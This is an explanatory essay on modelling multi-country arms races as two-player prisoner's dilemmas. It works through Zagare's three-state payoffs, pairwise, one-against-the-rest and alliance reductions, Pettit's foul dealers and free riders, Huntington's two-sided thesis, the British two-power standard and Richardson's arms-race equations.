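# Reducing arms races among many countries to a two-player prisoner's dilemma: when it works and what it hides

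## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and why are arms races described as one?

An arms race is a competition in which two or more countries build up weapons in response to one another, each trying to match or overtake its rivals. Arms races are expensive and can leave every competitor no safer than before. Scholars have often used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why governments enter them anyway. Their usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, which in its standard form has two players, although many arms races involve more than two countries.

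In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves each can make, and the payoff each receives for every combination of moves. Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide once whether to refrain from building a new weapon or to arm, without knowing the other's decision. The payoffs below come from a University of Michigan experiment that Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues describe in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

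| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 20, 20 | −20, 40 |
| **A arms** | 40, −20 | 0, 0 |

Each country prefers outcomes with higher numbers. If B refrains, A gets 20 by refraining too and 40 by arming, because it then has a weapon that its rival lacks. If B arms, A gets −20 by refraining and 0 by arming. Arming is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say that arming *dominates* refraining. B has the same payoffs, so it arms too. Both get 0, although each would have got 20 if both had refrained.

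The outcome in which both countries arm is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own move alone. A country that stopped arming would drop from 0 to −20. This is the only equilibrium in the game. Mutual restraint is not one because either country could go from 20 to 40 by arming.

The four payoffs have conventional names. T is the *temptation* to arm while the other refrains (40), R the *reward* for mutual restraint (20), P the *punishment* for mutual arming (0), and S the *sucker's payoff* for refraining alone (−20). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the philosopher Steven Kuhn defines the game by their order:

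T > R > P > S

The argument depends only on the order in which each country ranks the outcomes. The payoffs could be 4, 3, 2 and 1, and both countries would still arm. A large country's payoffs need not be comparable with a small one's, and neither government has to know how the other ranks the outcomes, because whether arming dominates for a country depends only on its own payoffs. Both countries can end up armed even when only one of them has this ranking. Suppose that A would prefer to refrain if B did, but would rather arm than be caught unarmed, while for B arming dominates. If A knows this about B, A expects B to arm and arms as well, and both are worse off than under mutual restraint.

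A promise does not help either. As the political theorist S. M. Amadae points out in *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), each player in a prisoner's dilemma defects even when guaranteed that the other will cooperate. If A were certain of B's restraint, A would have even more reason to defect and collect the 40.

### Changing one payoff

Each of the other games in the table differs from the prisoner's dilemma above in only one number.

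| Game | Order | T, R, P, S | What it implies about arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 40, 20, 0, −20 | Each country arms whatever the other does, and both regret the result. |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 40, **50**, 0, −20 | A country arms only if it expects the other to arm. |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 40, 20, **−25**, −20 | A country arms only if it expects the other to back down. |
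| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 40, 20, **30**, −20 | Each country arms whatever the other does, and neither regrets it. |

The stag hunt is named after a fable drawn from Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can leave to catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria: both countries refrain, or both arm. Both countries prefer the first. (T and P can be in either order, as long as both lie between R and S.) Here a believable promise does help, because a country that is sure the other will refrain wants to refrain too.

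In chicken, mutual arming is the worst outcome for both countries, and the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one country arms and the other does not. Pilisuk and colleagues note that their matrix becomes chicken if the payoff for mutual defection falls from 0 to −25. Chicken might describe a weapon so dangerous that a government would rather let its rival alone have it than have both sides hold it.

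Deadlock looks like the prisoner's dilemma from outside, because in both games each player does better by arming, whatever the other does. But an arms control treaty would leave the players of a deadlock worse off. A government may want the weapon for reasons unrelated to the other player, such as satisfying its own armed forces or facing a third country.

Three of these four games can end with both countries arming. The fact that two countries are arming against each other therefore does not prove that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Proving it requires evidence about how the governments rank outcomes that have not happened, above all mutual restraint.

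### How the matrix became a picture of the Cold War

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank that studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Their own purpose was more academic, to test whether a game's equilibrium is its natural solution. They doubted that it was, and had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row to see whether they would settle there. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the story, two suspects are held in separate cells, and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Yet both would serve less time if both kept silent than if both confessed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan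 Luce and Howard Raiffa.

Amadae writes that nuclear security was the first concrete problem game theorists thought the dilemma fitted, and that by the end of the 1960s they were also applying it to arms control. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), the psychologist Scott Plous described it as traditionally the most common game-theoretic model of the nuclear arms race. Those who used it claimed that the United States and the Soviet Union each did better by arming, whatever the other did, and that both would have preferred joint disarmament to the race they had. On this account, the situation alone is enough to start a race, even if nobody is aggressive or foolish. Ending it would take an agreement that changes the payoffs, for instance by penalizing violations, because goodwill would not be enough.

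The Michigan experiment shows how directly researchers applied the matrix to the superpowers. Pilisuk and colleagues gave each player twenty tokens and let 64 pairs of students choose, over 55 rounds, how many to convert. Each converted token took 1 unit from the player and gave the partner 2, so when both players converted all or none of their tokens, the payoffs were the matrix's 20, 40, 0 and −20. Half the students used plain poker chips. The rest used tokens with a missile pictured on the unconverted side and a factory on the converted side, and their instructions referred to an arms race and disarmament. By the last five rounds, 26 pairs were converting nearly everything, 17 were converting almost nothing, and 21 were in between.

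Individual scores on five personality measures, including one for internationalism, did not predict which players ended up in peaceful pairs and which in hostile ones. One student, an active campaigner for disarmament, kept rearming at his partner's expense and said afterwards that he had felt the challenge of the game. This fits the claim that character matters less than structure. But the same payoffs produced both kinds of pair, so the matrix alone could not have predicted the result of repeated play.

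The prisoner's dilemma was probably used more to describe the arms race than to guide policy. In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), the historian of science Benjamin Wilson reports that the dilemma seemed to many defence intellectuals to capture the nuclear standoff. In the version he describes, however, defecting means attacking, and each side strikes for fear that the other will strike first. This is a different game from one about building weapons, and taken strictly, it makes nuclear war all but inevitable. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on deterrence won him a Nobel prize for game theory, did not believe that, and he denied that theories of security owed anything to game theory. The game theorist Barry O'Neill calls the field's influence on nuclear strategy a myth.

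The prisoner's dilemma met objections even as a description of arms races. In an earlier article, also titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) used survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite to argue that each side had its own mistaken picture of the payoffs, rather than both sharing one matrix. Plous called this a "perceptual dilemma". Whether a given race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a disputed question of fact.

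### More than two countries

In August 2019 the United States left a 1987 treaty with Moscow that banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials cited Russian violations. Frank Zagare argues in *Multilateral Arms Races* (2021) that the withdrawal was aimed mainly at China, because the treaty kept the United States from placing such missiles in Asia to offset a Chinese build-up. A matrix with only the United States and Russia can represent this motive only as an unexplained increase in what the United States gains from arming.

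Game theorists have extended the dilemma to any number of players. The definition needs two conditions, which the psychologist Robyn Dawes set out in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). In terms of arms:

1. Each country gets more by arming than by refraining, no matter what the others do.
2. Every country is better off if all refrain than if all arm.

Suppose that a country's payoff depends only on its own move and on how many of the other n − 1 countries refrain. When k of the others refrain, it gets a(k) by arming and c(k) by refraining. The first condition is then that a(k) > c(k) for every k from 0 to n − 1, and the second is that c(n − 1) > a(0).

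For two countries, a(1) is T, c(1) is R, a(0) is P and c(0) is S. The conditions become T > R, P > S and R > P, which allow only one order, the familiar T > R > P > S. For three countries, fifteen orders of the six payoffs satisfy the conditions. Even under the natural assumption that a country always gains when one more of the others refrains, four orders remain. The n-player prisoner's dilemma is therefore a class of games, and its members can differ in ways that matter a good deal to a government.

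Zagare works with one of them. The payoffs to any one of three states are:

| How many of the other two refrain | If it refrains | If it arms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 4/3 |
| One | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Neither | −1/3 | 0 |

Arming raises a state's payoff by 1/3 in every row, and each state gets 1 if all refrain but 0 if all arm, so both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma hold. If one state arms alone, the other two still get 1/3 each. They resent the third state's advantage, but they are better off than if all three had armed.

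The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to a nastier kind of dilemma, which Kuhn discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pettit's main example is disarmament without an authority over the parties. Everyone would gain if all disarmed, but a single holdout could then subjugate the rest, leaving them worse off than if all had stayed armed. Dawes's two conditions allow both this game and Zagare's. The two-player dilemma is always of Pettit's kind, because the payoff for cooperating alone (S) is always below the payoff for mutual defection (P). Anyone who models a race among many countries as a two-player dilemma therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a lone violator leaves those who refrain worse off than an all-out race would.

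The temptation to arm can also vary with the number of countries that refrain. It is constant in Zagare's game. In the overgrazed common pasture, another stock example of a many-player dilemma, the temptation to graze grows as more of the others hold back, because those who keep using the pasture gain most from the others' restraint. If arming is the better choice only when most others arm, it is no longer a dominant strategy, and the game is a many-player stag hunt. If arming is better only when most others refrain, the game is a many-player version of chicken.

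These differences also apply to any pair of countries within the larger race. In Zagare's game, the payoffs T, R, P and S for two of the states depend on what the third does. They are 4/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3 if it refrains, and 2/3, 1/3, 0 and −1/3 if it arms. Both cases are prisoner's dilemmas, so an analyst who ignored the third state would still be right that the pair will arm and that both would gain from a treaty.

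A variation in the spirit of Pettit's example lowers one payoff, so that a state that refrains alongside one other while the third arms gets −1/6 instead of 1/3. The three-state game still meets both of Dawes's conditions, and the pair still faces a prisoner's dilemma if the third state refrains. But if the third state arms, the pair's payoffs T, R, P and S become 2/3, −1/6, 0 and −1/3. The pair is then in deadlock, because P is above R, and a treaty between the two alone would leave both worse off than the race. The analyst with the two-player matrix would still recommend that treaty. What must be true of a race among many countries for a two-player matrix to give the right answer?

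## How can a race among many countries be turned into a two-player game?

An analyst can reduce a race among many countries to two players by splitting it into a separate game for each pair of countries, treating all of one country's rivals as a single opponent, or treating each alliance as one player. Each method requires the payoffs to have a certain form, and a race can suit one method but not another. Zagare's race among three states is simple enough to try all three methods on.

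### Where Zagare's payoffs come from

Zagare builds the payoffs from a benefit and a cost. Each state that refrains from arming produces 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension or a smaller risk of war. All three states share this benefit equally, including any that arm. Restraint costs 1 unit, in security, money or domestic support, and the state that refrains bears this cost alone. The benefit-cost ratio, r, is the total benefit of one state's restraint divided by its cost, so here r = 2.

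Now suppose that n states are racing and m of them refrain. Together the m states produce rm units of benefit, and every state gets an equal share of it, rm/n. The payoffs are therefore:

- rm/n − 1 for a state that refrains
- rm/n for a state that arms

With n = 3 and r = 2, these formulas produce the payoffs already given for Zagare's race. For instance, if one state arms alone, m is 2, so that state gets 4/3 and the other two get 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 each.

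A state that switches from refraining to arming saves the cost of 1 but loses its own share, r/n, of the benefit that its restraint produced. It therefore gains 1 − r/n, whatever the other states do. In Zagare's race this gain is 1/3. Arming dominates whenever r is less than n. Each state gets r − 1 if all refrain and 0 if all arm, so every state prefers universal restraint to universal arming whenever r is greater than 1. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1 and n.

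### Splitting the race into pairs

In a *pairwise reduction*, state A plays one two-player game against B and another against C, and its payoff is the sum of the two results. For Zagare's race, each two-player game must have the payoffs T = 2/3, R = 1/2, P = 0 and S = −1/6. Each game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S, and the payoffs add up as follows.

| How many of A's rivals refrain | If A refrains | If A arms |
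|---|---|---|
| Both | R + R = 1 | T + T = 4/3 |
| One | R + S = 1/3 | T + P = 2/3 |
| Neither | S + S = −1/3 | P + P = 0 |

All six totals match Zagare's payoffs. The race is exactly the sum of three prisoner's dilemmas, one for each pair of states.

Each of the four numbers is A's payoff when all of its rivals make the same move, divided by the number of rivals. For example, when A arms against two states that refrain, it gets 4/3, so T is half of that, or 2/3. A's restraint gives each rival 2/3 but lowers A's own payoff by only 1/3, because A gets back 2/3 of the 1 unit it gives up. When this loss is split equally between the two games, a state that refrains loses 1/6 in each game and gives its opponent 2/3.

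These payoffs differ from those A and B face when C's move is held fixed, which are 4/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3 if C refrains. Those figures already include the effect of C's move and A's whole net loss from restraint, so adding the A–B and A–C versions would count both twice. A would appear to get 2 from universal restraint, when it gets 1.

Henry Hamburger worked out in 1973 which other games can be split in this way, and *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making* (Dawes, 1974) gives a short proof. Suppose all n countries have the same payoffs, which depend only on a country's own move and on how many of the others refrain. The game is a sum of pairwise prisoner's dilemmas if it meets the two conditions for a dilemma and its payoffs are *linear*, meaning that each additional country that refrains changes the payoff for refraining by a constant amount and the payoff for arming by a constant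 amount.

The proof takes only a few lines. If k of a country's n − 1 rivals refrain, a country that refrains collects R from k games and S from the rest, while one that arms collects T from k games and P from the rest:

c(k) = kR + (n − 1 − k)S

a(k) = kT + (n − 1 − k)P

Each additional refrainer raises c by R − S and a by T − P, whatever k is, so both graphs are straight lines. Conversely, if both graphs are straight lines, their endpoints determine all the points between them. Dividing the four endpoint payoffs by n − 1 gives R, S, T and P, and the sums then give the right payoff for every k.

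The two lines can have different slopes, but in Zagare's race both rise by 2/3 for each additional refrainer, so the gain from arming is always the same. Dawes calls the pairwise games *separable* when the slopes are equal, because each move can be split into an amount for the player who makes it and an amount for the opponent. In one of Dawes's examples, three people each secretly put a blue or red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its owner $1, while a red chip earns its owner $2 and costs each of the other two $1. Each person earns $1 more by choosing red, whatever the others do, but if all three choose red they get nothing, compared with $1 each if all three choose blue. An arms race has this form if a weapon brings its owner a fixed gain and does a fixed amount of harm to each rival, no matter who else is armed.

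The rivals can differ. Suppose that B is A's neighbour and C is far away, so that B's restraint is worth 1 to A and C's is worth only 1/3. A then plays a different matrix against each of them, but its total payoff is still the sum of its payoffs from the two games, as long as the value to A of B's restraint does not depend on what C does.

Even an exact split has two drawbacks. First, as Dawes points out, the pairwise payoffs depend on the total number of countries. If a fourth state joins Zagare's race and r stays at 2, T falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and R from 1/2 to 1/3, so the old matrix for A and B is wrong even though nothing has changed between them.

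The other drawback is more serious. In separate games, A could refrain towards B and arm against C, but in Zagare's race each state makes a single move that counts against everybody. This doesn't change the prediction for a single round, because arming is the better move in every pair, but it does change what a treaty is worth. Suppose A and B agree to refrain and C arms. If the games were separate, A and B could keep their promise to each other while arming against C, so each would get R + P = 1/2 and C would get 0. With only one move each, A and B get R + S = 1/3, and C gets 4/3. An analyst who forgets this will overrate the treaty for its members and miss most of C's reason to stay out.

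The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also stopped the United States from deploying the banned missiles against China, which had accepted no limits in return. Likewise, if A breaks an agreement and B arms in retaliation, B's new weapons threaten C as well.

### When the pairs do not add up

Some agreements are worthless unless everyone keeps them. Suppose three states consider banning a weapon so powerful that a single owner would cancel all the benefits of the ban. A state that refrains gets a payoff of 1 if the other two also refrain and −1 otherwise, while a state that arms always gets 0.

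If this game were a sum of pairs, a state that refrains would get 2R when both rivals refrain and 2S when both arm. Those payoffs are 1 and −1, so R = 1/2 and S = −1/2. When one rival refrains and the other arms, the pairs then give R + S = 0, but the true payoff is −1. No other values of R and S would fix this, because the first two cases determine both. An analyst working with pairs would conclude that a state breaks even by refraining alongside one rival, when it does as badly as if it had refrained alone.

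A quick test for three states with identical payoffs is whether the payoff for refraining when one rival refrains lies halfway between the payoffs for refraining when both rivals do and when neither does. The same must hold for arming. The variation on Zagare's race in which a treaty between two states left both worse off fails this test, because a state that refrained alongside one other got −1/6, and the midpoint between 1 and −1/3 is 1/3.

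Many races probably have payoffs that are not quite linear. The first few countries to refrain might reduce tension more than the last few, for instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Brennan and Brooks that this is the realistic case for shared benefits in general, and that the incentive to defect therefore grows as more people cooperate. Suppose that the first state to refrain gives every state 0.9, the second adds 0.6 and the third adds 0.3, while restraint still costs 1. The payoffs are:

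| How many of the other two refrain | If it refrains | If it arms |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows give T = 0.75, R = 0.4, P = 0 and S = −0.05, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, the pairwise payoffs add up to 0.35 for refraining and 0.75 for arming, both 0.15 too low. The pairwise model still correctly predicts that every state will arm and that all would gain from a general treaty. But because it ignores the curvature, it undervalues a treaty between two of the three.

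Linear payoffs are popular partly because they are easy to work with. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks (2023)*, which studies interactions in groups larger than pairs, notes that earlier models make each group's payoff a linear function of its members' moves, and calls this a serious limit on what the models can represent. The limit is most obvious when payoffs depend on a threshold. In a classroom game described by the online textbook publisher Runestone Academy, each player asks for either 1 point or 5. Everyone gets what they asked for if at least one person asks for 1, and otherwise nobody gets anything. With three players, someone who asks for 5 gets 5 whether one or both of the others ask for 1. If payoffs were summed over pairs, that player would get half as much in the first case as in the second.

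### One country against the rest

The political scientist Russell Hardin took a different approach. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to something they would all enjoy anyway. Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, analysed this problem first as a game of "Individual vs. Collective", and then as a game among all n members. Applying the first analysis to Zagare's race gives the matrix below, which shows A's payoff first and then the payoff to each of the other two states.

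| | B and C refrain | B and C arm |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 1, 1 | −1/3, 2/3 |
| **A arms** | 4/3, 1/3 | 0, 0 |

For A, this looks like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs T = 4/3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1/3. A does better by arming in either column.

The other side's payoffs are different. If A refrains, B and C each get 1 if they both refrain and 2/3 if they both arm. If A arms, they each get 1/3 if they both refrain and 0 if they both arm. A single opponent with these payoffs would refrain whatever A did, so only A would end up armed. But "the rest" are two countries that decide separately, and each gains 1/3 by arming, so all three end up armed. The matrix describes A's choice correctly, but it should not be used to predict what B and C will do.

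The sociologist Oliver (1993) observes in *Formal Models of Collective Action* that every account of collective action that uses payoff matrices since Hardin's article has treated the group as a single actor. Oliver adds that, in practice, scholars use the matrices to illustrate arguments they have already made in words. A matrix like the one above can fairly be used this way as long as the argument concerns only the country in the rows.

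This *one-against-the-rest reduction* does not need linear payoffs. For example, it can represent the all-or-nothing ban, which no sum of pairs could reproduce. The two columns become "both rivals refrain" and "at least one rival arms". Refraining pays 1 in the first column and −1 in the second, and arming pays 0 in both, so the table preserves all the payoff information.

A matrix with a single opponent works only if A's payoff depends on how many of its rivals refrain, and not on which ones. If A cares much more about its neighbour B than about distant C, its payoff when only B refrains is very different from its payoff when only C does, and the matrix can't show that difference. The pairwise reduction can, as long as the rivals' separate effects on A's payoff can be summed.

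The columns must also cover every case that could change A's decision. Suppose that five countries would each gain 3 from a regional arms limit, that the limit works if at least three of them refrain, and that refraining costs 1. It is tempting to draw two columns, one in which enough of the others refrain and one in which too few do. Arming is better in both. But this leaves out the case in which A's own move decides the matter:

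| | Fewer than two others refrain | Exactly two others refrain | More than two others refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **A arms** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the middle column, A does better by refraining, so arming is not dominant and the game is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma. It also has a second kind of equilibrium, in which exactly three countries refrain. None of the three would want to arm, since that would end the limit, and neither of the other two would want to refrain, since they already benefit from the limit.

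The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this correction for voters deciding whether to turn out. It adds that in a large group defection "almost dominates", because a voter can almost never know that the result depends on one vote. Five governments that watch each other's arsenals are much more able to know when the result depends on one of them, so leaving out the middle column is more dangerous in a model of an arms race than in a model of an election.

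Hardin proved that in the game among all n members, the outcome in which everyone cooperates would win a vote against any other outcome. In Zagare's race, universal restraint beats a lone armer by two votes to one, because the two states that refrained get 1 rather than 1/3. It beats every other outcome unanimously. With only two players, the vote between mutual restraint and a lone armer is a tie. A vote does not stop any country from arming, but a two-player matrix cannot show that a majority may prefer universal restraint to a lone armer when three or more countries are in the race.

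### Free riding and foul dealing

How the other countries would respond to one that arms alone depends on how badly it hurts them. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, Pettit calls the defector a *foul dealer* in dilemmas where a lone defection leaves the others worse off than if everyone had defected. A *free rider* only enjoys a benefit that the others provide, and the others are still better off than if nobody had cooperated.

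Free riders and foul dealers also defect for different reasons. Free riders expect the benefit to appear with or without them, and they would contribute if they knew that the benefit depended on it. Foul dealers would defect even then, because they want to exploit the others' restraint. In Pettit's disarmament example, knowing that everyone else will give up their weapons is the best possible reason to keep one's own.

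According to Pettit, the difference between foul dealing and free riding affects whether threats of retaliation are believable. If a foul dealer leaves the others worse off than they would be if everyone defected, they gain by defecting in return, so the foul dealer has to take that threat seriously. Mass retaliation against a free rider would leave the others worse off, so the threat isn't believable. Pettit concludes that foul dealing is less likely to last when the same parties meet repeatedly.

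By this test, a country that arms alone in Zagare's race is a free rider, because B's and C's payoffs would each drop from 1/3 to 0 if they both armed in response. A would no longer be a free rider if the benefit from restraint were small enough. If r were 1.2, for example, A's arming would leave B and C with −0.2 each, and they could raise their payoffs to 0 by both arming.

The pairwise games in Zagare's race, however, are foul-dealing, as two-player dilemmas always are. In the game between A and B, S is −1/6 and P is 0, so B seems to have every reason to answer A's arming with its own. But B also gets 1/2 from its game with C, which brings its total to 1/3 and leaves it still ahead. Anyone who looks at a single pair will therefore overestimate how credible a joint threat to retaliate is. B may still arm, because arming alone would raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3. The same is true of C,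 so restraint can collapse without anyone intending to punish A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia defines foul dealing differently, as any defection from a generally cooperative state that hurts those who still cooperate. A free rider's defection does them no harm. By that definition, a country that arms alone in Zagare's race is a foul dealer, because it lowers each of the others' payoffs by 2/3. Pettit's distinction is more useful for arms races because it separates the cases in which the others gain by retaliating together from those in which they do not.

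A country that arms alone might also leave only some of its rivals worse off than they would be if every country armed. Pettit mentions this case as a weaker form of foul dealing. For example, a new medium-range missile could be a disaster for the country next door but only an irritation to one on another continent. The two countries' threats to retaliate would not be equally believable, and a model that merges them into a single opponent omits this difference.

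### Alliances and giants

In a *bloc reduction*, the matrix of A against B and C describes two real players, because B and C are now allies who make one decision. Their payoffs then count as much as A's. The alliance does better by refraining whatever A does, and A arms. Zagare points out that this result is fragile because, once A has armed, either ally can raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by arming too. The reduction is correct only if the allies rank the outcomes the same way, decide together, and cannot defect on each other.

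Assuming all this without checking commits what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls the fallacy of composition, the belief that what is true of a group is true of its members. An alliance can have an interest in restraint even when none of its members does.

The mistake of modeling separate governments as two blocs can reverse the prediction from universal arming to universal restraint. With Zagare's payoffs and r = 3, each of four separate states gains 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 by arming, so all four arm, although all would prefer universal restraint. Suppose an analyst models them as two alliances of two. If both alliances refrain, every state gets 2. If only one does, its members get 1/2 and the members of the other get 3/2. If neither does, every state gets 0. Each alliance now does better by refraining whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. With two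 equal alliances, the dilemma remains only if r is less than 2.

Allies do not always act as one, even against a common enemy. Zagare cites a suggestion by Olson and Richard Zeckhauser that the United States spends a larger share of its income on NATO than smaller members do because it gets a disproportionate share of the benefit. The shared benefit comes from the alliance's military strength, so an ally free-rides by arming too little. Treating NATO as a single player leaves out this conflict among its members.

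The last case needs no alliances, only two countries so much stronger than the rest that the others hardly affect them. Suppose these two giants have the payoffs from the Michigan experiment, 40, 20, 0 and −20, and several small states can together lower a giant's payoff by at most 5. Adjacent payoffs differ by 20, so the small states can't change their order, and the two-player matrix is still reliable. If the small states could lower a payoff by 25, it would not be reliable, because the order could change. Mutual restraint would give each giant 20 if the small states refrained but −5 if they armed, which is worse than the 0 each giant gets when both giants arm and the small states refrain.

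Size can also remove the dilemma. In Zagare's model, a large state might receive so much of the total benefit that it gains by refraining even if no other state does. When r = 2, this happens if its share is more than half. Arming is then no longer dominant for that state and, as Zagare notes, the game is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma. Two equally large states cannot both have more than half, but if r were 2.5, each would gain by refraining if its share were just over 40%.

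Whether a rival is too small to matter may depend on what the largest powers do. Two countries with 10,000 warheads each might safely ignore a third that has 200. If they agreed to cut their arsenals to 300 each, they could no longer ignore it. A two-player matrix might therefore describe their race well but misrepresent the treaty that would end it.

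## Have real arms races been contests between pairs of countries?

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) argued that arms races never have more than two sides, which would make these reductions unnecessary. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or two coalitions, and called the idea of a "general" race among several powers fallacious. When many countries arm at once, he wrote, either they are not consciously reacting to one another or the general race is the sum of several two-state antagonisms.

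Huntington's definition guarantees part of the conclusion that arms races are two-sided, but he also argued from history that politics usually has to become two-sided before a race starts. Where many roughly equal states distrust each other, as in Renaissance Italy, no quarrel between two of them lasts long enough for a race, and governments rely on diplomacy, treachery and surprise attack. Where one state threatens everybody, as Napoleon's France did, the others form a coalition. States depend most on their own weapons when two of them, or two camps, direct their grievances mainly at each other and no important power is left to change sides.

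Weapons and budgets also limit how many rivals a state can race. A racing government usually aims for a certain ratio between its forces and a particular rival's, and the two must be building forces that can fight each other, since an army cannot counter a fleet. Huntington also thought that a state could not usually afford to race two rivals at once in different kinds of force. When Germany's army race with France slackened in the mid-1890s, Germany began a naval race with Britain, and when that slackened in 1912, it went back to building up its army.

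### The naval counterexamples

Zagare cites two replies, both about navies, and agrees with them. In 1962 D. C. Watt pointed to the race between Britain, the United States and Japan that ended with the Washington naval conference of 1922. In 1971 Colin Gray pointed to the early 1890s, when Britain was watching the French and Russian fleets and France was watching the Italian and German ones. Gray thought the standards these governments built to were too complex for "an exclusively bilateral interpretation".

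Huntington's list of thirteen arms races since 1840 suggests that he would have treated these examples as contests between two sides. Watt's example appears there as two races that both began in 1916, one between Britain and the United States and one between Japan and the United States. Britain and Japan were allies at the time, so Huntington had some reason not to list a race between them. But the United States had only one navy, and a battleship it built with Japan in mind also added to its strength against Britain. Part of Gray's example appears as "England v. France and Russia", with the two continental powers as a single side.

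The list also undermines Huntington's point about budgets. It has Germany entering three races in 1934, two on land against France and the Soviet Union and one in the air against Britain.

The Anglo-German naval race of 1898–1912 depended on other countries, even though it looks like a pure two-player contest. Admiral Tirpitz, who built the German fleet, did not at first try to match the British one. He wanted a fleet large enough that if Britain fought it, Britain would lose too many ships to defend itself against France and Russia. The value of a German battleship therefore depended on how many ships the French and Russians had, and on whether they were hostile to Britain. As Huntington himself explains, the plan failed because German shipbuilding pushed Britain to align with France and Russia.

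### A rule that needs three navies

Britain's Naval Defence Act of 1889 funded a programme based on what became known as the *two-power standard*. According to *British and Foreign Navies* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister in charge of the navy said that by 1894 the fleet would match the fighting power of any two foreign navies combined. In a December 1893 debate, also in Hansard, a speaker called matching the two next strongest navies in Europe a central part of British policy.

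Figures from the debate on the 1889 bill show how such a rule works. According to Hansard, an opponent who thought the fleet was already big enough quoted a forecast of each country's armoured ships for April 1890: 311,000 tons for Britain, 184,000 for France, 100,000 for Italy and 73,000 for Russia. France and Italy, the two strongest foreign navies, would have 284,000 tons between them, so Britain would meet the standard, at least by tonnage, with 27,000 tons to spare.

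If France added 20,000 tons, the British target would rise by 20,000. If Russia added 20,000 tons, the target would not change, because Russia would still be behind Italy, but if Russia added 40,000, it would overtake Italy and raise the target by 13,000. A model with only Britain and France cannot represent this rule. A sum of separate two-country models cannot represent it either, because Britain's reaction to a Russian ship depends on the size of the Italian navy.

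Huntington replied that even the two-power standard grew out of specific threats, and this may be true of the government's motives. For most of the 1890s, he could also treat France and Russia as one opponent, since they were allies. In the 1890 forecast, however, the French and Italian navies set the target, and those two countries were not a bloc. A French ship built to stay ahead of Italy raised the British target even if France had no new quarrel with Britain.

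### Richardson's equations

Suppose that Huntington was right and every general race is a sum of two-state antagonisms. It would still not follow that an analyst can study the pairs separately. The best-known demonstration comes from equations that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, began to develop around the end of the First World War. In Richardson's model for n nations, the arms of state i, written xᵢ, change at this rate:

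change in xᵢ = k × (sum of its rivals' arms) − a × xᵢ + g

The *reaction coefficient* k measures how strongly a state responds to each rival's arms. The *fatigue coefficient* a measures how much the burden of a state's own arms slows its further arming. The constant g stands for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rivals had no weapons. In the simplest version, all n states have the same k, a and g.

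To see whether the race settles, add up the equations for all n states. Each state's arms increase the total through the reactions of the n − 1 others and reduce it through the state's own fatigue. If X is the total, then:

change in X = [(n − 1)k − a] × X + ng

If (n − 1)k is less than a, the bracket is negative, so a large total shrinks and each state's arms settle at g/(a − (n − 1)k). If (n − 1)k is greater than a, and g is positive, the total grows faster and faster. In both cases, the gap between any two states shrinks at the rate a + k, so they end up equally armed. Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, derives these results and concludes that any international system of this kind becomes unstable if enough states join it.

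Suppose that k = 0.4, a = 1 and g = 1.

| Number of states | (n − 1)k | Where each state's arms settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Nowhere: they grow without limit |

A four-state race contains six pairs. Any pair would settle at 1.67 without the other two states, but the race among all four grows without limit. An analyst who checked all six pairs separately would miss this growth.

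The pairwise view can also mislead when the race does settle. Suppose two of the three states in a race, A and B, resolve an old quarrel, and g falls from 1 to 0.5 for both. An analyst who treats the arms of the third state, C, as fixed will expect A and B each to cut their arms from 5 to about 4.2. They actually cut them to about 3.2, because C reduces its arms in response, which lets A and B reduce theirs further.

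The table assumes that every state arms against every other, which Huntington would dispute. His three German races of 1934 suggest a different pattern, in which three states each react to a fourth but not to one another. Suppose k is 0.6 and a is 1. If the central state adds one unit of arms, each rival eventually adds 0.6. The central state reacts to all three increases by adding 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08 units, which is more than its first increase, so the race grows without limit. With a single rival it would have added only 0.36, and the race would have levelled off. The four-state race is unstable even though it consists only of two-state antagonisms that would each be stable alone.

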